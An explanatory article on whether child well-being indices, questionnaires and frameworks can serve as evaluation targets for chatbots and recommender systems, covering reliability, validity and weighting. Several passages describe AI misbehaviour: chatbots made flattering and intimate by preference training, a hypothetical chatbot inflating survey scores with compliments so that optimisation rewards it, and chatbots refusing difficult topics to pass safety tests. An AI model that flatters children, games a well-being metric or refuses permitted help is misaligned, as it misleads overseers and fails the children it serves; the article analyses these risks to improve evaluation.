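# Child well-being indices as evaluation targets for AI products

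## What would it mean to judge an AI product by a child well-being index?

A child well-being index combines several statistics about a population of children, such as death rates, literacy rates and life satisfaction, into a single score or ranking. Governments and international bodies have compiled these indices for decades, mostly to compare countries and to track one country over time. One of the best known is the league table of wealthy countries published in the Report Card series by Innocenti, the research office of UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children.

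According to an AI brief from UNICEF (2026), children are over three times more likely than their parents or caregivers to use AI systems, and research lags far behind adoption. The products that matter most here are chatbots and recommender systems. Some chatbots are general assistants, like OpenAI's ChatGPT, while others, like Character.AI and Replika, offer a companion with a personality. Recommender systems select and order the items a user sees, as in a video feed.

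In draft guidance from September 2020, UNICEF (2020) advised AI developers to tie their designs to existing well-being frameworks and metrics, preferably ones made for children, and to "adopt some measure of improved child well-being as a primary success criterion". That measure would then be an evaluation target, which is a measure someone uses to judge a product, whether to monitor it, decide on its release or give its developers a goal to optimise. The recommendation doesn't specify which measure to use or what baseline to measure improvement against.

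### Indices, scales and frameworks

The phrase "well-being measure" can refer to an index, a scale or a framework. An index, such as UNICEF's league table, describes a population. A well-being scale is a questionnaire, answered by a child or a parent, that scores one child. The shortest scales have a single question. In PISA, the OECD's school survey, 15-year-olds rate their current life from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". A well-being framework lists the dimensions that make up well-being, with or without a way of scoring them. *Designing AI to Help Children Flourish* (Ivey, Teubner and colleagues, 2025) applies a framework from Harvard University's Human Flourishing Program to children and chatbots. The framework's six domains are happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close social relationships,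 and financial and material stability. UNICEF and the LEGO Group developed another framework, RITEC-8, for digital play.

Only a scale gives each child a score, so only a scale allows a direct comparison between children who use a product and children who do not. A framework produces no numbers until somebody writes questions or tests for it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) split that work into four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit "systematized" version of it, the instruments that measure it, and the individual measurements. For well-being, these would be the everyday idea, the list of dimensions, the questionnaire and one child's answers. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the everyday idea to the instrument. A developer who borrows a ready-made questionnaire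 does the same, unless somebody checks that the definition behind it suits the product.

### How Report Card 20 becomes a ranking

UNICEF published the latest edition of its child well-being index in May 2026 in *Unequal Chances*, its twentieth Report Card. The report covers 44 countries that are high-income or belong to the OECD, and ranks the 37 with enough data. It divides well-being into three dimensions with two indicators each. An indicator is an observable quantity used as evidence of something less observable.

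| Dimension | Indicator | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Deaths between ages 5 and 14 | UN inter-agency estimates, 2024 |
| Physical health | Share overweight, ages 5 to 19 | NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, 2022 |
| Mental well-being | Share with high life satisfaction at 15 | PISA, 2022 |
| Mental well-being | Suicide rate, ages 15 to 19 | WHO Mortality Database, 2023 or latest |
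| Skills | Share proficient in both reading and mathematics at 15 | PISA, 2022 |
| Skills | Share who make friends easily at school at 15 | PISA, 2022 |

Deaths per thousand and percentages of satisfied teenagers are in different units and can't be combined directly, so the statisticians first convert each indicator to a z-score, which is the country's value minus the average across countries, divided by the standard deviation. They flip the sign where a high value is bad. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that on average 70 per cent of 15-year-olds report high life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that one country reaches 82 per cent. Its z-score is 12/8, or +1.5. If the same country has 9 adolescent suicides per 100,000, where the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, its z-score on that indicator is −1 after the sign is flipped. Its mental well-being value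 is the mean of the two, +0.25.

The statisticians then turn these dimension means into z-scores again, average the three, and rank the countries on the result. The second standardisation gives each dimension the same spread across countries. The mean of two z-scores has a standard deviation of √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the indicators. This standard deviation is about 0.95 when r is 0.8, but only 0.71 when r is zero. Without the correction, a dimension whose two indicators are weakly correlated would spread the countries less, and so have less influence on the final average.

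The overall ranking averages z-scores, so the size of a country's lead in each area counts as well as its place. This helps explain why the Netherlands, which comes first in mental well-being, also ranks first overall, even though Denmark places above it in physical health (1st against 5th) and skills (7th against 11th). Averaging also lets strengths offset weaknesses. Japan is 3rd in physical health and 32nd in mental well-being, a gap that its overall rank of 17th conceals. The United States has no overall rank because it lacks comparable data on life satisfaction.

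All of this suits comparisons between countries. UNICEF selects data for quality, relevance, coverage, recency, comparability and variability. It includes child mortality because many of the causes, such as road accidents, are largely preventable, and because rates differ considerably between countries. Neither reason applies to software, because a new version of a homework chatbot can hardly affect the number of road deaths. Also, four of the six indicators date from 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year, so the 2026 edition can contain hardly anything about the effects of chatbots.

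Even for mental well-being, the dimension closest to the subject, UNICEF's index uses only two indicators, life satisfaction and suicide. UNICEF chose them because they have the most comparable data, and says that a fuller picture would include depression, anxiety and more signs of flourishing. The index also counts every life-satisfaction answer above 5 as high, so it changes when a child moves from 5 to 6 but not from 6 to 9.

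One could still use the same method to rank chatbots instead of countries, based on the average life satisfaction of their young users, but z-scores would only measure each chatbot relative to the others. If every chatbot on the market made children equally worse off, the ranking would not change. Judging a product therefore requires comparing it with something outside the set, such as an earlier version or no product at all. For that comparison, the individual measures in the index matter more than the index itself, and the life-satisfaction question is the most obviously useful of them.

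### From a state of mind to a number

Nobody can observe a child's life satisfaction directly. It is what psychologists call a construct, the thing a measure is meant to capture, and an answer on a scale is evidence of it. The usual way of writing down the relation is

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, defines the loading as the direct effect of the construct on the answer, and the intercept as the answer expected from a person who is average on the construct. These definitions fit any scale. The error is everything else that affects a particular answer, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question.

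Two children can give the same answer even when one is more satisfied than the other. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, the construct is measured in standard deviations from the average child, the intercept is 7, the loading is 1.6 and the standard deviation of the error is 1.2. An average child in a good mood, with an error of +1, answers 8. A child one standard deviation more satisfied than average has an expected answer of 8.6, but also answers 8 if the error is −0.6.

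Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than this kind of noise. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes it as consistency when the testing procedure is repeated. In the example, the variance from real differences is 1.6² = 2.56 and the variance from error is 1.2² = 1.44, so reliability is 2.56/4.00 = 0.64. Averaging four equally good questions with independent errors would cut the error variance to 0.36 and raise reliability to 0.88, which is why most scales ask more than one question.

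Validity is harder to determine because it depends on how the scores are interpreted and used. The standard reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations for education and psychology have published jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. Its chapter *Validity* defines the term as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a proposed use, and calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect. The chapter names two common problems. A measure may leave out important parts of the construct, as life satisfaction does if it is read as mental well-being in general, or its scores may respond to something outside the construct.

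The equation shows why the second fault is such a problem for products. Suppose a chatbot asks its users the life-satisfaction question right after complimenting them, and the compliment raises every answer by 0.8 points without changing the children's lives. The intercept has then moved from 7 to 7.8. An analyst who assumes it is still 7 will divide 0.8 by the loading of 1.6 and report a gain of half a standard deviation. Reliability is still 0.64, so the usual check would not detect the error. More data would not help, because averaging over 10,000 children reduces the random error to about a hundredth of a point but leaves the 0.8-point shift unchanged.

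### What developers measure now

Most chatbots and recommender systems are judged by other measures. The oldest is engagement, the observable use of a product, such as clicks, messages, time spent and return visits. Ivey and colleagues quote figures from 2023 and 2024 showing that Character.AI's users spent roughly two hours a day on the service and talked to their companion 298 times a month on average. They also report that more than 150 million people had exchanged over ten billion messages with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. Engagement data is easy to collect, available immediately and covers every user, but it doesn't show whether a child comes back because the product helps or because nobody else is around.

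Satisfaction ratings come closer to asking the user. A person marks an answer with a thumb up or down, or picks the better of two, and developers train chatbots on these preferences. But the ratings measure what the person thought of the answer and reflect little about their life. Ivey and colleagues suspect that this kind of training makes chatbots more flattering and intimate, since people like compliments and having a confidant. A third measure is task success, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. It works well for homework help but is of little use for judging a conversation about a falling-out with a friend.

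Content-safety tests present a model with risky situations and score its replies. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety for young people, cites a typical study that put 25 consumer chatbots through 75 simulated conversations with adolescents in crisis over self-harm, sexual assault or drug use. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose models on appropriateness, empathy and referral to help, among other criteria. Such tests catch dangerous replies before a child sees them, which no well-being survey can do. But researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, who interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners for *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), criticize existing child-safety evaluations for assuming, without testing, that certain replies, such as refusals, are right, and for looking mainly at adversarial prompts and surface-level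 harms in the output. A model can also pass every such test while a child who talks to it each evening gradually stops seeing friends.

### Monitoring, release and optimisation

A well-being measure could be used in three ways. In monitoring, a company or public body tracks the well-being of children who use a product and investigates any change. In a release decision, the measure is one factor in deciding whether to release a new product or version. When the measure is an optimisation goal, engineers keep whichever version scores higher, or a training process adjusts the model to raise the score, much as Facebook and YouTube have used survey answers in ranking their feeds.

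Evidence that is enough for one role may not be enough for another. Kane (2013) argues in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that what one validates is a proposed interpretation or use, that more ambitious claims need more support, and that showing a score means what it should mean does not by itself justify acting on it. In an example from the *Validity* chapter, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course is no evidence that the test can decide who moves up a year or which teachers are good. Anyone who uses a test in a way its developers did not support has to supply the evidence for that use, including an AI company that adopts the PISA question.

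Monitoring involves the weakest claim, which is that young users of a product report a certain level of satisfaction and that the level has changed. This requires the intercept and the loading to stay roughly constant from one survey to the next, but nobody needs to know why the level changed. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation. The danger is that people will use the result to support a stronger claim without acknowledging the change. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes this pattern in deployed AI systems generally, where accurate data collected for one purpose become evidence for a claim they cannot support.

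A release decision needs support for the causal claim that children will fare no worse with the new version than without it, or that they will fare better if the standard is benefit. Testing this claim requires groups that resemble each other, a questionnaire that works the same way in both, and a trial long enough for harm to appear. Mistakes are also more serious. Wrongly approving a version exposes many children to harm, and withdrawing it later does not undo the months they spent with it. Wrongly rejecting a version keeps something useful from them. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) holds that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that assessors must justify what evidence they require based on the claim, the severity and distribution of error, how reversible the consequences are, and what alternatives exist.

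Optimisation requires the strongest assumption, which is that any change that raises the score, including changes nobody has made yet, will also raise well-being. One problem is chance. Suppose engineers compare 20 equally good versions, each with 1,000 children and the standard deviation of 2 points from the example above. The best-looking version will score on average about 0.12 points above the true common level. A second trial of the winner would reveal this error, but it would not reveal a version that wins by shifting the intercept, like the chatbot with the compliment, because the compliment would raise scores just as much the second time. A monitoring team may never encounter such a version, but a search for high scores will tend to find one, because raising the intercept is often easier than improving a child's life.

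The three roles are ordered by how much each has to establish, and the stakes don't always follow that order. Releasing an AI companion to 100 million users deserves more scrutiny than tuning a spelling game. For any one product and population, though, the optimiser has to establish most of what the other two roles require, and more.

### The case for a well-being target

Supporters' best argument for measuring well-being is that products already have targets. Engineers who tune a feed for watch time, or a companion app for return visits, are acting on a view of how children should spend their time, and declining to measure well-being leaves that view in place. Supporters therefore argue that the flaws of a life-satisfaction question should be compared with those of engagement, which isn't even meant to measure how the child is doing.

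Expert measures have also been debated for a long time. UNICEF has used the same six indicators since 2020, with published definitions and methods and outside reviewers, so anyone who thinks that overweight or friendship at school is the wrong thing to count can object and propose a replacement. People rarely challenge a metric that a product team picks for itself in this way. Parents are a weak substitute for public scrutiny. Ivey and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which more than half of American teenagers used chatbots, but only 37 per cent of those users' parents knew.

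A chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult can do well on a test that counts harmful replies. UNICEF's *Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children* (2024) notes that efforts to understand digital harm are growing fast while the benefits get less attention. A well-being measure that can go up as well as down would at least give developers credit for benefiting children.

Ivey and colleagues, who work at Harvard and the University of Southern California, have turned these ideas into policy proposals. Their brief asks the G20 governments to set up a task force on AI and child well-being. It also asks them to agree, with industry and standards bodies, on the design principle that technology should strengthen a child's capacity for connection, empathy and trust with other people without replacing those relationships. The brief derives specific rules from this principle. A chatbot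 should not claim to be human or to have feelings for the user, should not use unpredictable rewards or a stream of notifications to draw children back, and should let users set time limits. The rules would become a technical standard, with compliance tests, certification and independent auditors. They think companies should prove that their products benefit young people before deploying them widely.

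That last demand goes beyond what most official bodies ask, because benefit is a higher standard than safety and harder to test for. 5Rights Foundation's *Children are not test subjects* reports that 13 UN agencies and international organisations endorsed a joint statement that AI systems must never interact with children unless rigorous testing has shown them to be safe and their design respects children's rights.

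For measurement, Ivey and colleagues propose surveys of users, especially young people and their parents, run from outside the company. The sample questions include whether the AI strengthens or weakens relationships with others, whether the child confides in it more than in real people, and whether losing it would be a serious emotional loss. Children could also report creepy or manipulative exchanges inside the product. These questions are sensible and more relevant to chatbots than anything in Report Card 20, but they are not yet a scale because the brief gives no scoring rule, reliability data or passing threshold. Several also require children to judge cause and effect, and a lonely child who loves a companion app may sincerely answer that it helps even if it doesn't.

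The surveys are best suited to monitoring. Proof of benefit before wide deployment is a release test, and would need a limited trial with a comparison group, which the brief does not describe. The brief also calls for companies to publish "predicted proxies for those results" alongside the survey results. These are presumably easily measured quantities in the product's own data that forecast children's answers. Publishing them would let outsiders check the forecasts against the surveys. It would also give every product team a well-being number that updates daily, which the team could start tuning for without anyone having decided that the evidence is good enough.

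## How sound are the existing measures?

A company that wants to measure the well-being of its young users can choose from dozens of existing measures, many of which are labelled "validated". This usually means that a questionnaire passed certain statistical checks in one group of children, for a purpose such as recognising illness. Whether it would also detect the effects of a chatbot depends on what the questions cover, who answers them and how the answers are scored.

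### Eighty-two measures

Kang, Cruce and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary Conceptualizations and Operationalizations of Child Well-Being*, searched the literature up to August 2024 and narrowed 7,014 records to 74 articles describing 82 measures. For about 29 per cent of the measures, the articles reported no psychometric properties, such as reliability or evidence of validity, though researchers may have tested some of these measures elsewhere. Only 26 per cent of the measures were explicitly based on a theory.

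A measure's name does not reliably show what it measures. Of the 82 measures, 61 are labelled "child well-being", 11 "quality of life", five "life satisfaction", four "flourishing" or "thriving" and one "happiness", and Kang and colleagues found that researchers use these terms interchangeably. *Mapping the Instruments Used to Measure Well-Being on Children With Disabilities*, a smaller review, found that five of the ten instruments it examined measured quality of life, although studies had used them to measure well-being. Two companies could therefore both report a gain in "well-being" from questionnaires that share almost no questions.

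About 27 per cent of the measures cover the presence of well-being, 14 per cent cover only adversity, and 59 per cent cover both.

### Three widely used scales

KIDSCREEN, the PedsQL and the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire (SDQ) are much better documented than most. KIDSCREEN came out of a project promoted by the European Union, which its developers describe in *The European KIDSCREEN approach to measure quality of life and well-being* (Ravens-Sieberer, Herdman and colleagues, 2013). The PedsQL is an American questionnaire for children in medical care and the general population. *How young can children reliably and validly self-report* (Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle, 2007), co-written by its main developer, analyses the answers of 8,591 children. The SDQ is a British screening questionnaire for emotional and behavioural problems. Du, Kou and Coghill call it one of the most widely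 used tools in child mental health work in *The validity, reliability and normative scores* (2008).

| | KIDSCREEN | PedsQL | SDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and respondent | 8–18, child or parent | 5–18 for the child, 2–18 for the parent | 11–17 for the child, 3–17 for a parent or teacher |
| Length | 52, 27 or 10 questions | 23 questions | 25 statements |
| Dimensions | Ten in the long version, among them moods, autonomy, home life, friends and bullying; five in the middle one; a single score in the short one | Physical, emotional, social and school functioning | Emotional symptoms, conduct problems, hyperactivity, peer problems, prosocial behaviour |
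| Recall period | One week | One month | Six months |
| Internal consistency | 0.77–0.89 for the ten dimensions, 0.82 for the short version | 0.86–0.92 for the total score, depending on age | 0.73 in a British sample of over 10,000 |
| Main evidence of validity | Lower scores in children with health or mental health problems; agreement with similar scales | Lower scores in children with a chronic illness | High scores predict psychiatric disorder |

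KIDSCREEN's developers were thorough. They drew 2,505 statements from discussions with children and parents, cut them to 179, tried those out on 3,019 children and kept 52. They then tested the final questionnaire on 22,827 children in 13 countries.

The consistency figures in the table are values of Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how closely the answers to different questions go together. For k questions with an average correlation of r, it is roughly

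alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Among six-year-olds, Varni and colleagues found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the whole PedsQL and 0.59 for its five school questions. These alphas imply an average correlation between questions of about 0.21 for the whole questionnaire and 0.22 for the school questions, so nearly all of the difference in alpha comes from the number of questions. Researchers conventionally require an alpha of at least 0.70 to compare groups and 0.90 to judge an individual.

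Subscales often miss that standard even when the total score meets it. In *Disordered eating in a Swedish community sample of adolescent girls*, the SDQ's total score had an alpha of 0.77, but its four problem scales ranged from 0.58 to 0.67. Reliability also varies with the sample, so a company can't rely on the figure from a scale's original paper. In *Childhood visual impairment and health-related quality of life in Ghana*, the alphas for the PedsQL's child-answered subscales ranged from 0.54 to 0.73.

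Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, but tracking a product's effect requires comparing scores from different dates. Retest reliability is more relevant for that, because it measures how closely children keep their relative positions and scores when they answer again. Ravens-Sieberer and colleagues repeated KIDSCREEN after two weeks with about a tenth of their sample and got values from 0.56 to 0.77 for the ten dimensions. For the ten-question version, their paper gives 0.70 in the text but 0.55 in the results table.

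Even the higher figure leaves a lot of noise in one child's score. KIDSCREEN scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so a reliability of 0.70 implies a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.70), or about 5.5 points. The difference between two of a child's scores has an error √2 times as large, about 7.7 points. The score would therefore have to change by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, yet the average gap between mentally healthy children and those with noticeable problems is only 6.4 points. An app that tracked one child's score to detect harm would mostly pick up noise. Averaging the differences over 1,000 children reduces the error to about a quarter of a point, so these scales can still compare groups.

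### What the scales were validated for

Developers of these scales often test validity by comparing groups they expect to differ. Varni and colleagues found that healthy children scored higher on the PedsQL than chronically ill children at every age from 5 to 16, with effect sizes between 0.46 and 0.97 for the total score. On the short KIDSCREEN, the effect size was 0.67 for mental health problems and 0.31 for special health care needs. This is good evidence for a hospital that wants to know how its patients are doing. But a new version of a chatbot is unlikely to affect the average child as much as diabetes or cancer does, so a scale that can distinguish sick children from healthy ones may still be too coarse to detect the difference between two versions of an app.

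There is less evidence on whether the measures detect change over time. In a Spanish study, 54 per cent of the children answered KIDSCREEN again after three years. Those whose mental health had worsened on the SDQ also showed the largest declines on KIDSCREEN, including a drop of 0.81 standard deviations in psychological well-being. So KIDSCREEN scores do fall when a child's mental health deteriorates over several years. A company would want to know whether they also change over the weeks of a product trial, which the study didn't test.

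The evidence for the SDQ concerns how well it predicts psychiatric diagnosis. *Single Mothers by Choice*, a study of family life that used the questionnaire, cites figures in which children who scored above the 90th percentile had, on average, 15.7 times the odds of an independently diagnosed psychiatric disorder compared with lower-scoring children. If 5 per cent of the lower-scoring children had a disorder, that odds ratio would imply a rate of about 45 per cent among the high scorers, so more than half of the children flagged would have no disorder. This is acceptable in a screening test because a clinician sees the child next, but a product team that treated every high score as a case of harm would be wrong more than half the time.

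Both the SDQ and the PedsQL mainly count problems. The SDQ's total adds up four kinds of difficulty and leaves out the prosocial scale, while respondents to the PedsQL rate how much of a problem various things have been. A child with no problems gets the best possible score, whether thriving or just getting by. Among healthy 14-year-olds, 49 per cent already had the maximum score on the PedsQL's social scale. If a chatbot helped these teenagers make closer friends, those scores could not rise. Both measures could reveal some kinds of harm, but they are poorly suited to proving benefit, which is the standard Ivey and colleagues want companies to meet.

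The recall periods also cause a practical problem. Suppose a company gives children a new app and asks them to fill in the SDQ after four weeks. The questionnaire covers the last six months, about five of which came before the trial. KIDSCREEN covers only the last week, which avoids this problem but makes the score more sensitive to an exam or a quarrel that week.

### Who can answer, and from what age

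Parents can answer for children who are too young to fill in a form, but their answers often differ from the child's. Varni and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two people give identical scores. For the PedsQL total score, it was 0.51 at age five, 0.44 at six and 0.70 at fourteen. A Dutch school study of 8- to 17-year-olds, *Sex differences in children's health status*, found values from 0.34 to 0.58 for the same questionnaire. For KIDSCREEN, *Assessing quality of life in psychosocial and mental health disorders in children* cites a study of children with psychosocial problems in which agreement ranged from −0.17 to 0.66.

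Studies differ on where parents' and children's answers agree most. An earlier meta-analysis found correlations above 0.5 for physical functioning, which parents can see (such as whether a child can run), and below 0.3 for emotional and social life. In Varni's data, parents and children agreed more about emotions than about physical health at every age. Whichever pattern holds for a given scale, a survey of parents is weak evidence of how the child would have answered. It may be weaker still for chatbots, since many parents don't know that their child uses one.

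The lower age limit for self-report is in dispute. Varni and colleagues conclude that children can answer reliably from the age of five if the questionnaire suits them. The PedsQL for ages five to seven offers three answers, each with a happy, neutral or sad face, and the total score had an alpha of at least 0.86 even in this group. But about 70 per cent of the sample answered by post, and the instructions told parents of the youngest children to fill in their own version first and then help their child. The paper discloses that Varni holds the copyright to the PedsQL and receives money from the institute that charges companies for using it.

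A Dutch study suggests that this help strongly affects children's answers. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* (Hartman, Emons and Oort, 2026) compared 197 children aged five to seven who answered the PedsQL at home with a parent and 106 who answered at school with a trained assistant. At home, the children's scores correlated with their parents' at 0.31 to 0.55. At school, the correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.06, practically no agreement. Children with a parent beside them also rated their physical, social and school lives higher, by 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. These gaps are at least as large as most differences between healthy and chronically ill children of this age in the American data.

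Hartman and colleagues think that parents probably helped by explaining words and helping children remember. But the figures would look much the same if parents had steered children towards the answers the parents themselves had just given, and Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that closer agreement between parents and children doesn't prove greater validity. Schools and researchers also assigned whole classes to one condition or the other for practical reasons, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Alpha for the four subscales stayed below 0.70 in both settings. When asked about the past month, one five-year-old reported trouble walking but none with running, and explained that she had tripped in the schoolyard that day.

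*Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children*, a review of 81 studies, sets different age limits from Varni. It concludes that children under five can't report validly on their own health, that children up to seven think in either-or terms and need questions with two possible answers, and that those over eight can manage three. By this standard, both the PedsQL, which gives its youngest respondents three possible answers, and KIDSCREEN, which gives five from the age of eight, offer too many.

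KIDSCREEN's record with younger children is mixed. *The KIDSCREEN-27 Quality of Life Measure for Romanian Children Aged 6* reported an alpha of only 0.55 to 0.66, below the usual minimum for comparing groups, but still called the questionnaire suitable for six-year-olds. In *Enabling six- to ten-year-old children to self-report their wellbeing*, Kurtzhals, Melby and colleagues (2025) got better results by changing the format. They showed 788 Danish children short videos with each question read aloud and coloured faces for the answers, and alpha was 0.65 to 0.89. They also reworded questions that children had misunderstood. For example, the Danish word for feeling "bad" had made children think of being physically ill.

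For a product used mainly by teenagers, self-report is a reasonable basis for comparing groups. For children aged eight to eleven, it needs simple answer options and some testing with the children concerned. Below eight, children's answers depend heavily on who is in the room, and a chatbot that read out the questions would also affect them by an unknown amount.

### The two-source theory

Even reliable answers are of little use if the questions omit much of what matters. In *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being*, Raghavan and Alexandrova set out to explain what the many indicators are supposed to measure. They begin with the main philosophical theories of well-being and find that none fits children well.

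Raghavan and Alexandrova argue that feeling good is not enough for well-being, because a calm child can be doing badly. Visitors to understaffed orphanages often meet children who hardly cry, because the children have learned that nobody will come. Children can also do well without always feeling good, since well-loved toddlers have tantrums. Theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, on reflection, assume an ability to plan and weigh goals that young children lack. Raghavan and Alexandrova find the Aristotelian idea of developing one's powers more promising, but they add that a theory must not treat childhood merely as preparation for adulthood.

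On their own theory, a child is doing well to the extent that she meets two conditions. She develops the stage-appropriate capacities that would equip her for a successful future in her environment, and she engages with the world in ways appropriate to a child, for instance with curiosity, spontaneity and emotional security. Both conditions are necessary, together they are sufficient, and neither can make up for a lack of the other.

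A measure that covers only the first source would give a high score to a tutoring app that raised marks by taking up every free afternoon. If a measure covers only the second, a companion chatbot would score well for keeping a lonely 12-year-old cheerful while she stopped learning how to make friends. Life-satisfaction questions risk this second mistake because they record how the child sees her life now. Raghavan and Alexandrova therefore want objective outcomes, such as school readiness and experience of bullying, alongside children's own reports, though they accept that self-reports may become more adequate as children mature.

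In *Using Concept Mapping to Assess the Theoretical Congruence and Content Validity*, a companion to the review of 82 measures, Kang, Spitzer and colleagues (2026) checked the measures against this theory. Three researchers independently sorted 540 domains by whether they matched one of the theory's elements, another kind of well-being or only a related concept. Most measures only partly reflected the theory. Many focused on developmental milestones or deficits and neglected children's day-to-day experiences, and several items labelled "well-being" actually measured adversity.

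This result matters only to people who accept the theory. A hedonist, for example, wouldn't mind that a happiness scale ignores future capacities. Raghavan also co-wrote the study, so the theory was applied by one of its own developers. Two of the theory's central terms remain unclear. Raghavan and Alexandrova don't define a successful future and suggest relying on what a community agrees about adult life, which raises the question of whose values count. They also admit that it is hard to define "child-appropriate ways" without circularity. Still, a product team can use the two conditions as a checklist before it collects any data.

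### Does validation avoid theory?

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron criticize how researchers validate measures. Researchers are supposed to define the construct, write the questions, and then test whether the scores behave as expected. The tests usually include factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways, and comparisons with other scales and with facts about people's lives. Alexandrova and Haybron consider this method sound in principle, but argue that in practice researchers rush the first step and rely on statistics for the rest.

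PANAS, a popular mood questionnaire, for example, passed the standard tests even though it omits joy, sadness, anxiety and tranquillity. Its developers started from a long list of English words for moods and removed those that added little statistically. They kept "attentive", "alert" and "strong", which seem far less important to whether somebody is happy than the moods they dropped.

They also object that the tests are too easy to pass. Nearly everything in this field correlates with nearly everything else, so two scales can both show plausible correlations and still lead to different conclusions about what matters. In one global survey, people's ratings of their lives tracked material prosperity more closely, while their feelings tracked things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. More correlations can't show which is the better measure of well-being, because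 that depends on what well-being is.

Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. In a European study that used KIDSCREEN, children aged 8 to 12 with cerebral palsy who could answer for themselves reported a quality of life similar to other children's on nearly every dimension that allowed a comparison. Researchers will interpret this as a failure of the scale or as a finding about the children, depending on whether they assume that disabled children must fare worse. Raghavan and Alexandrova warn against assuming that disability means low well-being.

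Defenders of validation reply that it already involves theory. As Lange and Grünbaum (2023) point out in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, nobody can say which correlations to expect without some idea of what well-being is. They also describe Alexandrova's own later argument (2017) that validation can give us confidence in well-being scales. When independent measures converge, we have some reason to trust them. Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature and solved it by alternately improving their crude thermometers and vague theories.

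Lange and Grünbaum think this defence works only if researchers are willing to change their theory of well-being when the data keep contradicting it. Suppose a theory says that students fare well by discovering and developing their talents, but students who score high on self-discovery are as depressed as everyone else. A researcher following normal scientific practice would treat this as evidence against the theory. Many moral philosophers wouldn't, because they hold that we work out what is good for a person by reflection and that survey data are irrelevant. In their view, a scale built on the wrong theory doesn't measure well-being, however well it performs.

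A company doesn't have to resolve this dispute, but it can't avoid taking a position. Alexandrova and Haybron want validation studies to discuss, at least briefly, why the construct being measured matters to well-being. They would count it against a measure if no theory of well-being gives its construct any importance. Life satisfaction would pass this test, but time spent in an app would not.

### Adding up the dimensions

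Even with a sound scale for every dimension, someone has to decide how much each dimension counts. For example, two imaginary products could be scored from 0 to 100.

| | Safety | Autonomy | Relationships | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 76 |
| Product B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

B scores higher when safety, autonomy and relationships have equal weight, and A scores higher when safety counts for 60 per cent. If autonomy and relationships share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B once safety counts for more than 3/7 of the total, or about 43 per cent. The children's answers don't show whether safety should count for more or less than that.

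Collecting more data doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two sets of weights. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, B's lead under equal weights is about twice its standard error, and A's lead under the other weights is more than three times its standard error. Both leads would count as statistically significant, and a larger sample would make both more certain. A company that chose its weights after seeing the scores could therefore announce whichever winner it preferred and report a statistically significant lead.

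Averaging also assumes that 20 points mean the same everywhere on the scale and in every dimension. Lange and Grünbaum note the standard objection that a step from 2 to 3 on a well-being scale may not equal a step from 6 to 7. And if some parts of a good childhood can't compensate for others, as Raghavan and Alexandrova hold about their two conditions, a weighted average is the wrong calculation whatever the weights. An evaluator could instead set a minimum for each dimension. With a minimum of 55, product A would fail on autonomy despite scoring 90 for safety. The minimum is also a value judgement, but it is easier for readers to see than a weight inside an average.

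## Can well-being dimensions be turned into tests of product behaviour?

Well-being scales consist of questions for children to answer. Developers can also test the product itself by giving it scenarios and scoring what it does, as they already do in content-safety tests. They choose a dimension from a well-being framework, name a product behaviour that would serve it, write a scenario in which the behaviour could occur, and set a rule for scoring the result. Each step can change what the test measures. Competence is a good example because it sounds easy to test. A homework chatbot should help the child reach the answer rather than simply supply it.

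### RITEC-8 and its toolbox

Competence is one of the eight dimensions of RITEC-8. RITEC stands for Responsible Innovation in Technology for Children, a project that UNICEF and the LEGO Group founded and the LEGO Foundation funds. The first version, from 2022, drew on workshops with 300 children in 13 countries and survey data on more than 35,000. UNICEF updated it after a second round of research, in which children played video games. According to UNICEF's *RITEC Design Toolbox*, the framework is now based on research with 787 children, most of them aged 8 to 12, in 18 countries.

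For each dimension, the table paraphrases UNICEF's definition, which concerns digital play, and adds an example of a chatbot behaviour that a developer could test. The examples are not part of RITEC-8.

| Dimension | Meaning in digital play | A chatbot behaviour to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Children are safe and feel safe | Warns a child who types in her home address |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | The design represents diverse children and meets their access needs | Draws a child who looks the way the user described |
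| Autonomy | Children choose freely how to play and feel in control | Lets the child end a conversation without protest |
| Emotions | Children experience, recognise and learn to regulate emotions | Helps an angry child name the feeling before she answers a friend |
| Competence | Children see themselves as able and gain a sense of mastery | Helps the child reach the answer and does not simply supply it |
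| Relationships | Play brings social connection and belonging | Encourages a child to make up with a friend |
| Creativity | Children use curiosity and imagination to invent and experiment | Asks for the child's own idea before it suggests a plot |
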